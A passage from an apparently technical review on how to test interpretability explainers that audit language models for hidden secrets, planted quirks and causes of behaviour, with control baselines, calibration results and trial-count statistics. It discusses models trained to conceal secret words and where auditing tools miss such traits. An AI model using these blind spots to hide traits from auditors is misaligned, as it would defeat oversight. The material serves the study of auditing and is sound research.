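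| Planted traits | Trains a known secret into a target | The explainer misses things that are there |
| Simple probe | Trains a linear classifier on the same activations | The explainer overlooks information, or does no better than a much cheaper method |

Removing the activations is the easiest control to run, and it has already shown that the oracles' correct answers on censored topics could be produced without them. An explainer trained with activations may behave oddly without them, so a fairer control is to train a second version that never gets them, as Li and colleagues did for patching. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp built the control into their test by asking oracles the same questions about 20 targets, each with its own secret word. Without activations, an oracle's input would be identical for all 20, so no method could be right more than one time in 20.

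The text-only control can use a copy of the explainer's base model to test whether the explainer does more than recover the text and answer from it. If the tester wants to know whether an auditor would gain anything by using the explainer, the control can use the strongest model available instead.

Giving the explainer activations from a different model shows how strongly a correct answer counts as evidence. Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked for secret words in descriptions of fine-tuned models and counted how often each word came up for the wrong model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that were hiding something else. If it appeared in 80% of the descriptions of the model hiding "book", a mention would be twice as likely for the right model as for a wrong one. If "moon" appeared in 20% of descriptions for the right model and 1% for the others,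 a mention would be 20 times as likely for the right model. A mention of "moon" would then be much stronger evidence, even though the explainer would find "moon" less often.

The best example of the identical-token control comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They applied the public NLAs for four open models, without further training, to copies of those models that hid "moon", "ship" or "snow". All the copies received the same prompts, which contained none of the three words. Where the text was identical, the explanations named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion can't explain this difference. However, the three copies had different weights, and detecting a difference is harder when one model processes the same words in two contexts.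 The oracle that Jakkli and colleagues tested on incomplete puzzles could not detect such a difference.

A random split of the data is a weak test of generalization. If a dictionary has 50 features for programming errors and 40 of them go into training, each of the other ten will closely resemble some of those 40. The tester should hold out all 50. Blasi Núñez and colleagues held out whole tasks when they trained an oracle, and it scored 92.5% on identifying languages, 85.3% on news topics and 84.1% on telling singular from plural, where guessing gives 50%. They took this as a sign that the oracle had learned to read activations in general. But all three properties are visible in the text, so an oracle that only recovers text could pass too. Testers therefore also need a control that rules out text inversion.

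Planting traits in a model is the most direct way to measure how often an explainer misses something, but the result depends heavily on how researchers plant them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as favoring Italian dishes when food comes up. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then trained further models to imitate the first group's outputs.

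With an oracle's help, an investigator model that didn't know the quirk identified it 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in their imitators. The rate was 5.6% for imitators of models trained by preference optimization. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct fine-tuning on unnatural text leaves traces that an imitator doesn't pick up. They advise testers to use many training methods and not to trust the result for any single model. All the models had about 1 billion parameters, so the percentages won't carry over to frontier models, but the warning about relying on one training method probably will.

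When an explainer misses information, a linear probe helps show why. If the probe finds the information, the explainer should have been able to find it too, as with the oracles that learned to ignore a secret word in Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments. If the probe also fails, the information may not be there.

The simple baseline can work without activations. Torrielli and colleagues tried 13 signals from the target's computation to predict which tokens would produce an explanation about a threat, such as an instruction that an attacker had inserted into the prompt. A classifier that used only the token's position and its role in the conversation beat the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. They also repeated the analysis with shuffled labels, a check that probes need too. Shuffling the labels should bring any method's AUC down to 0.5.

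### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Ordinary behavior is harder to use in a test because nobody planted its cause. *Would this change your answer?* solves this problem with experiments on the target. Adam Karvonen, who also led the work on activation oracles, ran the experiments with colleagues at Anthropic.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

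An automated pipeline called CHIVE finds such cases. The target answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, 30 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt and writes a yes-or-no question to detect it. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, and a separate model uses the question to measure how often the behavior occurs after each edit. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

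The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims were plausible, because the agent had thought each edit worth trying. Filters removed claims with vague causes, results that didn't reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

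Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five calls to one tool, which could be an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with labeled features. It couldn't edit the prompt or change the activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. These are the AUCs:

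| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions much worse. The results changed little with more or fewer tool calls, with more positions read, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings. The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B was the target model.

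The predictors used what the tools returned, but it misled them about as often as it helped. In one case, Gemma had to look up streamers' goals on the video site Twitch and chose the channel "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Overall, the NLA lowered Opus's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%.

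The explanations usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUC by just 0.001.

This result also helps explain why the same tools do well on planted secrets. A secret word stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt. In the cases from CHIVE, the cause is in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which of many visible details matters. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, in which case a better explainer wouldn't help.

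The test favors the transcript because it covers only causes that editing the prompt can reveal. A tool that found a cause outside the prompt, such as faulty training data, would get no credit. Nobody knows the highest possible score, since some edits may have effects that can't be predicted without running them. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) argues that activation-based methods can still show which internal representations carry an edit's effect, even if they don't help predict it.

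*Would this change your answer?* also questions whether explainers are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which supporters often say is their main use. The researchers took four behaviors from Anthropic's NLA case studies, including the Russian replies, and described them to two older Claude models whose training data predated the NLA paper. A model's first three guesses included the cause suggested by the NLA at least 60% of the time. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, an auditor should ask a language model for hypotheses before crediting an explainer with a discovery.

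### How much confidence does one answer deserve?

Even an explainer that is wrong most of the time can be useful if its users can tell which answers to believe. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp compared five ways to estimate which answers to believe, using four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They tested each method on 6,000 samples per oracle, one for each combination of 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target and three questions for the oracle.

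They used two main measures. One is the AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones by their confidence. The other is the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if an oracle gives 80% confidence to 100 answers and 60 are right, the gap for those answers is 0.20. The table shows the AUC followed by the calibration error:

| Source of confidence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
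|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for listed candidates | 0.940 / 0.078 | 0.936 / 0.080 | 0.922 / 0.090 | 0.959 / 0.131 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 0.829 / 0.057 | 0.851 / 0.147 | 0.724 / 0.177 | 0.887 / 0.134 |
| Probability of the written answer | 0.840 / 0.255 | 0.835 / 0.131 | 0.666 / 0.037 | 0.905 / 0.151 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.812 / 0.425 | 0.778 / 0.069 | 0.635 / 0.181 | 0.813 / 0.088 |
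| Number stated by the oracle | 0.516 / 0.582 | 0.404 / 0.753 | 0.500 / 0.783 | 0.531 / 0.562 |

Listing the candidates worked best. The program computes the probability p that the oracle gives to each of the 20 words and divides it by their total:

confidence(w) = p(w) / Σ p(w′)

This also raised accuracy, from 22–43% in free text to 53–65%. Most wrong answers in free text were words such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the question. For example, if an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.5, the candidate "moon" 0.1 and the other 19 candidates 0.02 in total, it will probably write "secret" in free text. When only the candidates are compared, "moon" gets 0.1/0.12, or 83%.

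When the auditor can't list the possible answers, the best calibrated method was to ask the same question 20 times and use the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the confidence estimate. Other methods were better calibrated on some oracles but much worse on others. The best amount of sampling randomness also varied, but five targets with known words were enough to set it. Bauer and colleagues used agreement as a filter on the same kind of task. Unfiltered answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised this to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. Because the filter discarded more than half of the correct answers, it is acceptable for choosing leads but not for ruling out a secret.

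Asking the oracles to state their confidence as a number was useless. Gemma-2-9B gave "100" nearly every time, and Qwen3.6-27B gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp attribute the inflated numbers to a general tendency of chat models. However, the probability the oracles assign to the label "very high" predicts correctness fairly well.

These confidence scores have limits. Every target in the study had a secret from a list of 20. Scoring the candidates would still pick one of them for a model with no secret, perhaps with high confidence, so the auditor should first try the method on ordinary models. Agreement measures only whether an oracle gives the same answer repeatedly, which it can do even when the answer is wrong.

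The order of the options can also influence an answer, so Donnelly and colleagues asked their question about evaluation and deployment with the options in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose an oracle tends to pick whichever option comes last, and its preference for "evaluation" is −1 when that option comes first and +3 when it comes last. The average is +1, a modest preference for "evaluation" that would have been hidden if the question had been asked only with "evaluation" first.

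### Confirming a label on the target

Anyone with access to the target can check a label by running the target on new texts that fit the label and on similar texts that don't. The texts should cover the label's whole range, including cases that fit it in an unexpected way.

Han and colleagues' SAGE system automates this process with GPT-5. It reads the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes several explanations, including at least one about what should not activate it. For each explanation, it writes a test text and measures the feature's activation. It then accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it or tries another text to find out why the prediction failed. Once it has tested every explanation, it combines the accepted ones into a final label, which can cover several meanings.

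One feature of Qwen3-4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", but the feature was active only on "can't". Another feature, in Gemma-2-2B, had a label about locks in multithreaded code. SAGE confirmed this label in Python, C++ and Java. It also found that the feature was inactive on "He turned the lock on the door", which added an explicit limit to a label that was already roughly right.

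Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with ordinary Neuronpedia labels, also written by GPT-5, on ten random features from each of four layers in three models. The table gives generative accuracy and predictive accuracy, which is a version of the simulator score, averaged over the four layers:

| Target | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
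|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy rose in all 12 layers, partly because SAGE revises its labels until texts written from them activate the feature, which is nearly what the score measures. The smaller gains in predictive accuracy are a better guide to how much more of the feature's behavior the labels describe. The results for single layers are also imprecise, because the test covered only 120 features across all layers. For Qwen3-4B, even the tested labels failed more than half the time.

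Showing that a feature caused a particular answer requires an intervention, because new texts can't show this. Suppose the label is "the user speaks Russian" and the target has replied in Russian. The tester should write down the expected result before switching the feature off to see whether the target replies in English. For comparison, the tester can switch off another feature that was equally active. If that also stops the Russian replies, the first result is only weak evidence for the label.

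An NLA's reconstruction score can't replace this step. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* reports that rebuilding an activation more accurately doesn't necessarily reproduce the model's behavior more accurately. Using an independent reconstructor also helps, because it can catch meanings that only the original explainer and reconstructor share.

Editing the prompt is often the simplest way to check a claim about why a model behaved as it did. A full CHIVE investigation cost about $1.90 in API fees, excluding the cost of running the target model. An auditor who can afford the experiment should run it instead of relying on the explainer.

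### How many trials are enough?

Suppose an explainer finds the planted trait in every one of n test models. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Showing with 95% confidence that an explainer's miss rate is below 5% takes 59 trials without a miss, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. The same calculation applies to labels. If 59 varied texts fit a label and all of them activate the feature, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such texts do.

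Completing 59 trials without a miss is a demanding standard for current explainers. The best oracle in Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments named the exact word 94% of the time under the easiest conditions. An oracle with that accuracy would have less than a 3% chance of meeting the standard. Even an explainer with a true miss rate of 1% would have about a 45% chance of missing at least once in 59 trials. A tester who allows one miss needs 93 trials to show the same 5% limit on the miss rate.

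The trials also have to be independent, so many prompts for one model don't count as many trials. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp's 6,000 samples involve only 20 secret words, and accuracy varied about tenfold between words. If an explainer never missed on 20 words, the bound would be about 14%, regardless of the number of prompts per word. The 56 models in *AuditBench* have 14 kinds of planted behavior. A perfect record on all 56 would give a bound of about 5% if each model counts as a trial, but 19% if each kind of behavior does.

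The bound also applies only to traits like those tested. An explainer could pass 299 trials on directly trained models and still miss most of the traits in models that learned by imitation.

### Screening and assurance

People can use an explainer for screening, to decide what to examine first, or for assurance, where its results serve as evidence that a model has no hidden problem. These uses require very different error rates, especially when the relevant features are rare.

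Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 features, of which 20 matter for safety. An explainer flags 90% of the features that matter and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that matter | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other features | 4,999 | 94,981 | 99,980 |
| Total | 5,017 | 94,983 | 100,000 |

Only about one flag in 279 is right, so a single flag is not enough to conclude that the model has a dangerous feature. But the explainer is useful for screening, because it cut the number of features to examine by 95% and kept 18 of the 20 that matter. At the 3.6 minutes per neuron the human expert took in Choi and colleagues' study, checking the flagged features would take about 300 hours, compared with 6,000 for the whole dictionary.

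A second test can shorten the list. If it has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, it leaves about 16 features that matter and 250 false alarms. Running the target on new texts is a good second test because it measures the feature directly and is less likely to repeat the explainer's mistakes. Asking the same explainer again would repeat many of them.

Testers should measure the false alarm rate on ordinary cases from the same setting. Torrielli and colleagues used a dataset in which attackers try to take over a model told to protect an access code. Their judge classed 68% to 86% of the explanations as about the threat. Even a model that nobody was attacking could lead to such explanations, because it would be following its instructions to guard the code.

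Screening can also save effort by skipping most of a transcript. On the other three datasets in that study, explaining only the 5% of positions that looked most promising from the structure of the conversation achieved 95.8% of the success rate of explaining every position. Success meant getting at least one explanation about the threat, so this method can find a lead but leaves most positions unexplained.

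Assurance depends on the two features in the table that the explainer missed, because they matter and would remain in the model even if people examined all 5,017 flags and fixed every problem they found. With a miss rate of 1% instead of 10%, the chance of missing at least one of the 20 would still be about 18%, assuming independent misses. If the misses share a cause, such as a blind spot from training on the same model, the explainer could miss all 20.

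A clean result is worth more when the explainer rarely misses. Suppose one model in ten has a single dangerous feature, and people correctly dismiss every false alarm. If the explainer catches 90% of such features, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

The investigator identified quirks in the imitating models of Szablewski and colleagues at a rate of only 16.3%. If the explainer catches a trait at that rate, a clean result lowers the chance that the trait is present only to 8.5%, so the auditor learns almost nothing. Nobody knows which catch rate is more accurate for a trait that arose naturally in a frontier model.
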